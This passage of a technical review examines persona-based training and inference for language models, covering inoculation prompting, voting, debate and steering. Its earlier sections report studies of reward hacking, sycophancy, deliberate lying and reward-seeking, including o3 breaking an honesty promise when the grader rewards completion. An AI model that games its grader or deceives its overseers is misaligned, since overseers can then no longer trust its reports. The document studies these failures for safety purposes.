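After stratified inoculation, the original prompt can still trigger misalignment. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) tested this on three models of 27 to 32 billion parameters. In the cases that allowed a fair test, typing the original instruction brought back misalignment in 12–32% of answers. The paper's own method replaces the instruction with an invented token that users cannot type, which reduced the rate to at most 8%. This method worked on reckless advice and on cheating to score well, but failed on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and harassment.

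### What reinforcement learning changes

All the inoculation experiments so far used supervised training, whereas GRPO reinforces differences between the model's own rollouts. If every rollout under the bookkeeper persona is fussy, fussiness cannot vary with reward within a group, so Soubki and colleagues' covariance is zero for that prompt. If only some rollouts are fussy and those are more often correct, training will favour fussiness. The zero-covariance case gives a reason to expect inoculation to work in reinforcement learning, but it doesn't guarantee it, because updates under one prompt also affect the model's behaviour under others.

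The most important test in reinforcement learning is by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), who studied models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks in realistic training. According to Dubiński and colleagues, using a prompt that permitted the cheating (an inoculation prompt) both to sample the rollouts and to train on them reduced wider misalignment by 75% to 90% when the prompt was absent at test time. Rewriting the prompts afterwards and training the model to imitate the episodes worked less well. Africa and Holmes report that Anthropic has used inoculation in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6, but they also cite a 2026 study in which it only partly protected against reward hacking.

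MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that later safety training on chat removed misalignment in chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tasks where the model acted as an agent. A developer who tests only conversations could miss the remaining misalignment too.

To bring supervised training closer to the conditions of reinforcement learning, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on its own filtered answers, which were deliberate lies in reply to trivia questions. When given the exact training prompt, the trained model gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's lies. It gave none when given harmless or opposite prompts. Training on a model's own answers did not help every model. In a separate test on DeepSeek-V3.1, including the written reasoning in the training data lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 6.3% to 3.1%. Both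 changes make supervised training more like RLVR, so conditional traits may be weaker after RLVR than after ordinary supervised training, but none of these experiments used a reward.

Recontextualization changes the prompt between sampling and training. Ariana Azarbal and colleagues sampled answers under prompts that discouraged misbehaviour, then trained on them under prompts that permitted it, so that the model learned to behave well even when permitted not to. Tan and colleagues cite it as a technique that can reduce gaming of flawed rewards in reinforcement learning. The effect depends on the direction of the change, and in another case study they cite, removing the text that explained a behaviour made reward hacking more common after training.

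### What this implies for a rotating pool of personas

No published experiment seems to have trained a model by reinforcement learning on a rotating pool of personas and then measured its traits without a persona prompt. The rest of this section is inference, much of it from studies of supervised training.

A trait that belongs to only one persona will probably stay mostly with that persona. If only the kindergartener uses baby talk, the persona explains the baby talk, much as the name Bob explained the Spanish. A trait that helps under many personas is more likely to spread to the default character, because no single persona predicts it. Such traits can be welcome, like double-checking, or unwelcome, like guessing what the checker wants.

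Riché and Warncke used thousands of rewordings in most of their tests, whereas PerMix-RLVR used only 25 personas. Even a varied pool leaves some cues constant. For example, every persona prompt may begin with "You are" or appear in the system prompt. Riché and Warncke warn that even the tokens marking the start and end of a system prompt can serve as a cue. A model could then learn to show a trait under any persona but not under the plain prompt.

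The step that transfers skills to the plain prompt probably carries the greatest risk. Filtered distillation and policy correction take responses written under a persona and train the model to produce them without the persona. This is close to the reverse of inoculation, because it removes the text that explains the trait. If a response written under the bookkeeper persona reaches the correct answer but hides a mistake in its working, filtered distillation trains the default character to hide mistakes too. Relying on shared weights avoids training the default character directly on such responses, but it transferred little skill in the experiments with strategy prompts.

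A developer can reduce the risk by screening the rollouts before the transfer step. A classifier, or a person reading a sample, would pass only correct responses with no sign of an unwanted trait, and the developer would use doubtful ones to train the model only under their original persona. Dymkiewicz and colleagues' results support this rule, though only for supervised training. Screening will miss some cases, because models can pick up traits from text that shows no visible sign of them. Keeping plain rollouts in the mixture may help too, but a plain rollout with an unwanted trait still earns full reward if its answer is correct.

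### Beliefs about the grader

Conditions that describe the grader need separate tests, because they can teach the model to adjust its behaviour to whoever is judging it. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) try to use this in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* by labelling each training prompt with a description of the evaluator, including its weaknesses, and then using the label of a stricter or fairer evaluator after training.

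Their reinforcement learning experiment used a 7-billion-parameter model and one-digit additions. The model had to judge whether a user's answer was right. Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point, and accepting it earned s points, where s varied from 0.5 to 1.5 and the label told the model how easily this evaluator was swayed. At test time, the label described an evaluator who could not be swayed at all, a case the model had never met in training. The table gives averages over nine runs:

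| Training | False-positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| No label | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Labels shuffled at random | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct labels | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The model learned to follow the label in six of the nine runs with correct labels and stayed sycophantic in the other three. The comparison with runs that lacked correct labels favors the method. If all values of s were equally common, accepting a wrong answer earned 1 point on average, the same as rejecting it, so the reward gave a model without correct labels no incentive to improve.

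In a supervised experiment, the researchers trained a model on politically slanted articles. A label asking for unbiased writing raised even-handedness from 49.8% to 64.8%, though the untrained model scored 82.0%. In both experiments, the good results came with the favourable label in the prompt, so they do not show how the model would behave under the plain prompt, which does not describe the evaluator.

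Models can also act on beliefs about grading that no prompt mentions. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. To measure it, they train two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set describes a grader that rewards finishing the task and a company leadership that values honesty, and the other reverses the two preferences. A large difference in behaviour between the copies shows that the belief about the grader matters. The researchers train the beliefs into the weights because a model might recognise a statement in the prompt as a test or not believe it.

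They applied the method to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from one long run of reinforcement learning without safety training. In one coding task, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest and could finish only by breaking the promise:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards completion | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
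| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Across 14 coding tests, later versions also followed the grader's preferences more often on harmless choices such as quotation mark style. The results changed little over the run when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and company leaders, so a general increase in suggestibility is unlikely to explain the shift. Training a different model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 points.

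The effect may depend on the model or the amount of training. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 4, 2026), vigji tried to replicate the effect with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR, but did not find it. Reinforcement learning evidently does not always produce reward-seeking, but the o3 results still strengthen the earlier argument against using beliefs about grading to diversify rollouts.

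### Whether variety itself favours reward-seeking

A rotating pool might encourage reward-seeking even if no persona mentions a grader. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) presents a mathematical framework for the pressures that make traits more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in every environment, such as reward-seeking, over strategies that work in only one. *Physics of RL* similarly found, in an earlier toy model, that reward-seeking could start out rarer and still dominate after training if the training was varied enough.

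As a simplified example, suppose a local trick starts out 1,000 times as common as a general strategy, both succeed equally often, and each update multiplies the odds of a successful strategy by 1.01. After 1,000 updates in one environment, the trick is still 1,000 times as common, because both have grown by the same factor. If the 1,000 updates are split evenly across ten environments, each with its own trick, each trick gets 100 updates and grows 2.7-fold. The general strategy gains from all 1,000 and grows about 21,000-fold, so it ends up nearly eight times as common as any trick.

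It is unclear whether personas count as variety in this sense. A new persona changes the prompt but not the problem or the checker, so a trick that works on the problem usually works under every persona. The prediction applies more naturally to habits that depend on the persona. With 25 personas, a habit that earns reward only under the bookkeeper persona gets about one twenty-fifth as many updates as a habit that earns reward under all of them. Careful checking and sound reasoning are also general strategies, so the same pressure can improve a model. Which general strategy the model learns depends on what it tries and how easily it can fool the checker.

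### A test plan

The developer should choose the traits to measure before training starts. The list should include the traits each persona is likely to bring, such as recklessness from a daredevil, as well as sycophancy, dishonesty and cheating on tests. Each trait needs a scoring rule that ignores the persona's voice. The developer then measures every trait before and after training, under four kinds of prompt:

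| Prompt at test time | Example | What an increase after training suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | The task alone | The trait has entered the default character |
| Training personas | "You are a bookkeeper." | The model has learned the trait at least under these personas |
| Unseen personas | "You are a beekeeper." | The trait now comes with persona prompts in general |
| Near-paraphrases | "You keep accounts for a living." | The cue is broader than the exact training text |

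A trait that rises only under the training personas is probably conditional on them. If it also rises under unseen personas but not under the plain prompt, the persona format itself may be the cue. Dymkiewicz and colleagues tested each model under 16 system prompts, and several of their categories are worth adding to the paraphrases, including contradictions ("You are not a bookkeeper"), unrelated prompts that share a keyword, and irrelevant statements. The developer should also run the plain prompt with the usual system prompt and with none.

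Reinforcement learning can change traits without any personas, so the plan needs a control run on the same problems with only the plain prompt. If sycophancy under the plain prompt rises from 2% to 7% after training with personas but only to 5% in the control run, the personas account for 2 of the 5 percentage points. Similar comparisons with the placebo run and the run without a transfer term, both described earlier, can isolate the effects of the personas' content and the transfer step, respectively.

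Detecting rare traits requires large samples. In one of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, a model still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time under a coding prompt after training on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. A sample of 100 answers would miss this behaviour about two-thirds of the time, and a sample of 800 would miss it about 4% of the time. The developer also needs to test several training runs, because the same trigger can produce a trait in almost every answer from one run and in none from another. Some of the tests should be agent tasks with real opportunities to cheat.

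If any conditions describe the grader, the developer should add Højmark and colleagues' test with opposing documents and compare the model before and after training. The model's position on the Assistant Axis can give a useful early warning during training, but the axis may change as the weights change, so it can't replace behavioural tests.

If a harmful trait appears under the plain prompt, the developer can remove the persona it came from, or exclude that persona's rollouts from the transfer step, and retrain from a checkpoint saved before the trait appeared. If the trait appears only under certain personas, users may still trigger it with a similar prompt, so it is safer to leave those personas out of the pool.

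## Combining the answers of several personas at inference

A developer can also use personas after training, by asking the model the same question under several personas and combining the answers. In a majority vote, the most common final answer is selected. A verifier (a program that checks answers) or a judge (a language model that rates them) can instead pick one. In a debate, each persona reads the others' answers and may revise its own before the vote. The developer can also merge the personas inside the model by adding a mixture of their effects to its internal activations, then sample a single answer.

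Combining several answers often works better than using one, even without personas. In 2022 Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency, which samples many solutions from one prompt and takes the most common answer. In 2023 Yilun Du and colleagues reported that debate between copies of a model beat a single answer, but that comparison can't separate the benefit of debating from the benefit of sampling more. For the same reason, the fair baseline for eight personas is eight samples from the plain prompt.

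### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose five voters each answer a question correctly with probability p, independently of one another. The chance that at least three are right is

p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)²

At p = 0.6, the vote is correct 68% of the time, eight points more than a single answer. At p = 0.55, it is correct only 59% of the time. So if personas lower each voter's accuracy from 60% to 55%, the vote does no better than one answer without a persona.

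If all five voters make the same mistakes, the vote's accuracy stays at 60%. Mistakes can coincide simply because some questions are harder than others. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 30% of the time on the other half, which also averages 60%. Voting makes the most likely answer even more likely, whether it is right or wrong, so five votes raise accuracy to 99% on the first half and lower it to 16% on the second, for an average of 58%.

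This calculation requires the right answer to win an absolute majority. If the wrong answers are scattered, the right one can win with fewer votes. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) proves that with enough independent voters the most likely answer almost always wins, even if its probability is well below one half. Scattering helps more with open numerical answers than with multiple choice, where wrong voters have few options.

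Researchers often express the overlap between voters as an effective number of votes:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here N is the number of voters and ρ is the average correlation between whether one voter is right and whether another is. With ρ = 0.3, eight voters are equivalent to N_eff = 2.6 independent ones. The formula follows from the variance of the share of correct votes, which *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives as p(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N. As N grows, N_eff approaches 1/ρ, so at ρ = 0.3 even a thousand voters are equivalent to only 3.3 independent ones. Eight voters reach the same value if ρ falls to 0.2. The best argument for voting with personas is that a modest fall in correlation can raise N_eff more than any number of extra samples.

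Voters can make many of the same errors even when they are different models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

### Persona votes against plain votes

Choi and colleagues provide a rare comparison at equal budgets. They took votes among five answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, once with plain prompts and once with personas that earlier research had selected for similar subjects. The personas for mathematics were an assistant, a mathematician, a lawyer, an economist and a programmer.

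| Benchmark | Single answer, plain | Single answer, personas | Vote of five, plain | Vote of five, personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.1% | 80.5% | 94.0% | 93.7% |
| Professional medicine | 78.7% | 78.9% | 79.4% | 82.4% |

On GSM8K, personas lowered average individual accuracy by almost seven points but barely changed the accuracy of the vote. If the voters' mistakes were independent, voting at these average accuracies would reach about 98% without personas and 95% with them. The plain vote fell four points short of its figure and the persona vote only about one, so the personas' mistakes probably overlapped less, just enough to offset their lower individual accuracy. In medicine, personas did not lower individual accuracy, and the vote gained three points. A gain is expected if personas reduce overlap without lowering individual accuracy, but this one amounts to roughly eight questions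 and could be chance.

There are similar hints from a task that depends on interpretation. *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction* (2026) used 31 personas to judge which stories were alike, and majority votes beat nearly every individual persona. The category of personas that filled the bottom five individual scores did better in a vote than the category that dominated the top five. A tuned set of eight personas scored 82.0% on the 200 development questions but 70.5% on the test, barely above the 70.3% for a vote among all 31. These comparisons don't include repeated samples without a persona, so they can't show that the personas were necessary.

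Strategy prompts brought no clear gain on harder problems. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, entered gpt-oss-120b in a competition with 50 olympiad-level problems and took a vote among up to eight attempts at each. With a general step-by-step prompt for every attempt, the model solved an average of 39.3 problems per run over 21 runs, with a standard deviation of 1.7. Replacing three, five and six of the eight prompts with instructions to try small cases, work backwards or classify the problem first gave scores of 40, 40 and 38, respectively.

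Nitarach concludes that more diversity makes performance worse, but each mixture had only one run, and all three scores are within one standard deviation of the baseline. Single runs are unreliable here, since a prompt to write code first scored 41, then 38 and 34. Still, the results rule out a large benefit, at least for these strategies.

The paper's explanation is that attempts sampled at high temperature already have uncorrelated errors. It estimates ρ separately for each problem and gets a negative number in all 19 cases. With v correct votes out of N and p̂ = v/N, the estimate is

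ρ̂ = [v(v − 1) / (N(N − 1)) − p̂²] / [p̂(1 − p̂)]

This expression simplifies to −1/(N − 1) for every value of v. With eight votes it equals −0.143 whatever the model does, so the negative estimates come from the formula. It remains unknown whether varied strategies could have reduced the overlap.

The clearest success came from combining two clearly different methods. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (Saparkhan, Hawasly et al., 2026) combined solutions reasoned in words with solutions written as programs. Accuracy rose, the number of samples needed fell by a factor of 9.3, and two samples were enough for 78.6% of tasks. Agreement between a written argument and a program is stronger evidence than agreement between two written arguments, because the same mistake is less likely to affect both. Personas would need to change the method to a similar degree, and the measurements described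 earlier suggest that they often don't.

### What debate adds to a vote

Debate lets the voters correct one another, but it also lets mistakes spread. Across seven benchmarks, Choi and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 72.1% accuracy with single answers, 73.8% with the best form of debate and 76.9% with a simple vote among the initial answers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%, respectively. Debate was less accurate than voting even though it used further rounds of answers.

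The theory treats each agent's belief as a set of counts. Suppose an agent starts with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so it answers correctly 60% of the time. It then reads five answers from agents with the same counts and adds one to the matching count for each. On average three of the five are right, so the new counts average 6 and 4, and the agent's expected accuracy is still 60%. This makes its accuracy a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. The result assumes that right and wrong answers are equally persuasive.

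Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, ran the largest of these tests, with 23 open models of 0.6 to 109 billion parameters. Three agents answered in three rounds, which makes nine answers, and the control was a vote among nine independent samples from the same model. Each task below had 100 questions:

| Task | One plain answer | Vote of nine plain answers | Plain debate | Persona debate |
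|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 90.6% | 91.5% | 90.0% |
| GSM8K | 87.9% | 91.0% | 91.2% | 88.5% |
| MMLU (academic questions) | 69.9% | 76.8% | 76.5% | 75.2% |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6% | 80.6% | 78.3% | 73.9% |
| Average | 80.4% | 84.8% | 84.4% | 81.9% |

Plain debate roughly matched the vote but used 3.4 times as many tokens, because the agents had to reread one another's answers. In the transcripts, agents corrected a wrong answer about twice as often as they abandoned a right one, so right answers were somewhat more persuasive than they are in the martingale model. Nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange.

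Persona debate was 2.9 points worse than the plain vote. To find out why, Ferreira and colleagues took 50 strange personas, including a Zen master who speaks in koans, and formed teams of three that ranged from nearly identical to very different, as measured by each model's internal representations. The most similar teams lost 4.3 points on GSM8K and 7.3 on CommonsenseQA relative to plain debate, and more varied teams lost the same or slightly less. The researchers call this loss a "persona tax" because it comes from using personas at all, not from the differences between them.

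They suggest that varied personas do a little better because their mistakes overlap less. Yet more varied teams did not disagree more often in their first answers, where such an effect should appear. The tax tended to be smaller for more capable models, and with the largest model, Llama 4 Scout, persona debate beat the nine-sample vote on MMLU (87% to 83%) and CommonsenseQA (91% to 89%). The personas were far stranger than the doctor and mathematician of Choi and colleagues, and nobody had matched them to the task. Because every persona team debated, the comparison doesn't show how nine persona answers would have done in a simple vote.

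Long debate transcripts can also distort such comparisons by filling the context window. With five models that write long reasoning, this led agents to return empty answers, which counted as wrong. Debate appeared to trail sampling by 1.8 points at matched temperatures, but the gap almost disappeared when the context window was large enough.

### When one correct answer is enough

A reliable verifier changes the calculation, because the right answer no longer has to be popular. What counts now is pass@n, which for n independent attempts with different success rates is

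1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

At least one of five independent attempts succeeds 99% of the time if each has a 60% chance of success, and 98% of the time if each has a 55% chance. The five-point drop in each persona's accuracy that cancelled the gain from voting lowers this rate by less than one point.

On hard problems, combining personas can lower accuracy without a verifier but raise it with one. Suppose the plain prompt solves a problem in 5% of attempts, so at least one of five attempts succeeds 23% of the time. If four personas never solve it and a fifth does so in 30% of attempts, one attempt from each gives a correct answer 30% of the time. A majority vote would almost always fail with either set. A developer with a verifier should therefore choose personas for what they add to the others, as in the selection rule for training. The developer could also reuse the training conditions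 after training, as in the coverage test of ICE.

The possible gains over voting are large. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, 14 points more than the vote, although lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions probably account for some of the difference. On the olympiad problems, Nitarach reports that gpt-oss-120b solved about 45.5 of the 50 within 20 attempts, while voting over eight attempts solved 39.3 on average. Part of that gap comes from the extra attempts, and the rest from right answers that lost the vote.

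Many tasks have no program that can check the answer, so a language model has to judge it, and varied prompts can help the judge too. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) compared 12 prompts that each checked a different aspect of a proof with the best single prompt repeated 12 times. The varied prompts gave more accurate and more consistent verdicts, even though the researchers chose the voting threshold for the repeated prompt with hindsight. Merging the 12 prompts into one long prompt also did worse than using them separately. Each of these prompts covers a different part of the checking, but judges given different personas may all look for the same errors.

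### Training separate modes and sampling them evenly

A model may ignore a request for an unusual method, so Wu, Goyal and Raghunathan (2025), in *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling*, train the methods into it. They divide the training solutions by mode, meaning the way of solving the problem, then either train a separate model on each mode or train one model with a different prefix for each. At inference, half of the attempts go to each of two modes. If the modes succeed with probabilities p₁ and p₂, then

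pass@k = 1 − (1 − p₁)^(k/2) · (1 − p₂)^(k/2)

Suppose the first mode solves a problem in 20% of attempts and the second never does. With eight attempts, an even split succeeds 59% of the time. A model that picks a mode at random for each attempt succeeds 57% of the time, so the split by itself adds little. The larger benefit comes from avoiding collapse onto one mode. A model that uses the successful mode in only 5% of attempts succeeds 8% of the time, while one that uses it in 95% succeeds 81% of the time. If collapse onto either mode is equally likely, the average is 45%, compared with 59% for the even split.

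The proof that an even split is better assumes that, for every problem, the model favours neither mode on average. If the model usually picks the mode that works, dividing the attempts evenly wastes half of them.

The main experiment used Countdown, a puzzle of combining given numbers to reach a target. The two modes were depth-first search, which follows one line of calculation as far as it goes, and breadth-first search, which extends many lines together. Each search skipped unpromising branches, so each solved some puzzles that the other missed. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 163,000 solved puzzles. After standard training, a model used mostly one kind of search on many puzzles, even when the training data contained equal numbers of both.

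On 500 ordinary puzzles, separate models raised pass@1024 by up to 8% over standard training, with the same or slightly lower accuracy on a single attempt. The gain was up to 20% on adversarial puzzles, which the researchers chose because one of the two searches almost always failed on them. A single model with prefixes beat standard training at most sizes but gained less than separate models. As a control, the researchers also trained separate models on a random division of the data. This sometimes helped, presumably because any two separately trained models differ a little, but it never beat dividing the data by search method.

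In mathematics, the modes were the solutions of two teacher models. Training on a plain mixture of both was usually no better than training on the better teacher alone. Mode-conditioning beat both, by up to 10% for a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and 15% for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on MATH-500. On AIME 2025, a mode-conditioned 7-billion-parameter model needed 256 attempts to match the pass@1024 of standard training. Prefixes generally worked better than separate models here, probably because the two modes share much knowledge. Teachers also differ in style, so these results are weaker evidence about method than the Countdown results.

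The researchers also applied reinforcement learning to the separate models. Single-attempt accuracy matched that of standard training, but pass@k was higher with two or more attempts. They left the prefix version for later work because they believe it would need an extra reward for following the prefix, a difficulty that also arose with PrAg-PO's templates. All of these gains are in pass@k, so they apply where a verifier is available and don't show whether majority voting would improve.

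### Merging roles inside the model

Merging avoids the cost of several answers. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, Many Minds*, call their method Mixture of Roles. They start with seven written roles, such as mathematician, skeptic and doctor, and turn each into a steering vector, the average difference it makes to the model's activations. The method adds further vectors that blend these seven. For each question, a small network called a router selects a few vectors eₙ and gives them weights wₙ:

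v = Σ wₙ · eₙ

The method adds v to the activations at the last token of the question, halfway through the network, and the model then writes one answer.

Training leaves the language model itself unchanged. After supervised training of the vectors and the router, a form of GRPO samples several combinations of roles for each question and reinforces those that lead to better answers. This resembles training with persona-conditioned rollouts, except that the system learns only which roles to use. The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and medicine:

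| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 65.9% | 69.7% |
| One written role, average of seven | 66.6% | 69.8% |
| One written role, best of seven | 68.1% | 70.6% |
| One role as a steering vector, average of seven | 68.4% | 70.5% |
| Debate | 68.6% | 71.6% |
| AgentVerse (recruited experts discuss and vote) | 69.3% | 72.4% |
| Mixture of Roles | 69.3% | 71.5% |

Mixture of Roles used about a twentieth as many tokens as the multi-agent methods. It beat the best single-agent method by about one point on each model. The scores imply that each benchmark had 500 questions, and with that many, a one-point lead is close to what chance could produce. Mixture of Roles also had training that most of its competitors lacked. In an ablation, learning the vectors helped more than learning to choose between them, so much of the gain may come from tuning the model to the tasks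 rather than from combining roles.

The comparison has no repeated-sampling baseline. A multi-agent method uses about as many tokens as 20 plain answers, and the tests of debate suggest that a vote among those answers would be hard to beat. Mixture of Roles could still be the better choice for a developer who can generate only one answer. It produces no extra attempts for a verifier to choose from, though the developer could create some by sampling different combinations of roles.

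### Several voices in one chain of reasoning

A model can also bring different perspectives into a single answer. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue that models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length do this without being told to, and that it helps them. They used a language model judge to check responses to 8,262 problems for four behaviours: asking and answering questions, shifting perspective, conflict between perspectives, and reconciliation. They compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, a model from the same base without the long reasoning, on the same problems and adjusted for the length of the reasoning. The share of responses with repeated questions and answers was 35 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-R1, and the share with shifts of perspective was 21 points higher.

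The judge also divided the reasoning into voices with different personalities and expertise. It estimated the number of speakers well on transcripts of human debates without speaker labels. This shows that it can separate voices when several exist, but not that a model's reasoning contains several. The definitions make that harder to establish, because they count "Wait, that can't be right" as a conflict of perspectives, and a single writer checking a sum might write the same words.

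To test for a causal effect, Kim and colleagues steered an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They found an internal feature that is active on exclamations of surprise such as "Oh!" in conversation, and strengthened it while the model solved 1,024 Countdown puzzles. Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, and weakening the feature lowered it to 23.8%. As a control, they strengthened randomly chosen features. Those linked to conversation raised accuracy by only 4.2 points more than the others, so most of the gain is specific to the surprise feature. Strengthening that feature also made the model check its work far more often, which could explain the improvement even if the model wasn't simulating different voices.

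The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-3B, a base model, on Countdown by reinforcement learning, with 90% of the reward for a correct answer and 10% for the format. Accuracy rose from near zero to about 58% in 250 steps. Questions and conflicts became more common, although nothing rewarded them directly. However, checking and backtracking also became more common. Shifts of perspective increased until about step 160 and then declined, but accuracy did not fall.

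A second experiment gives better evidence of cause. Before reinforcement learning, one copy of the model learned from 500 dialogues in which two to four personas solved a puzzle together, and another learned from solutions to the same puzzles written in one voice. Both sets contained only correct final answers. After 40 steps of reinforcement learning, the dialogue model reached about 38% accuracy and the monologue model 28%. With Llama-3.2-3B, the figures after 150 steps were 40% and 18%. The paper is inconsistent about later training. Its text reports a lasting advantage for the Llama model, but the caption of the learning curves states that both versions eventually converge. Dialogue training also sped up learning on a different task, spotting false political claims, but that comparison was with a model that had no such preparation.

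This experiment supports the claim that the dialogues caused faster early learning, because the dialogues and monologues had the same puzzles and equally correct answers, but it doesn't isolate the effect of using several voices. In the sample dialogue, one persona proposes a step, another finds that it misses the target, and they recalculate. The sample monologue goes straight to the solution and checks it once. The dialogues may therefore have taught the model to notice and repair mistakes, a habit that reinforcement learning can build on with or without multiple personas. A stricter control would rewrite each dialogue in one voice and keep every proposal, objection and correction. If the model learned just as quickly from the rewritten version, the use of several voices would not explain the faster learning.
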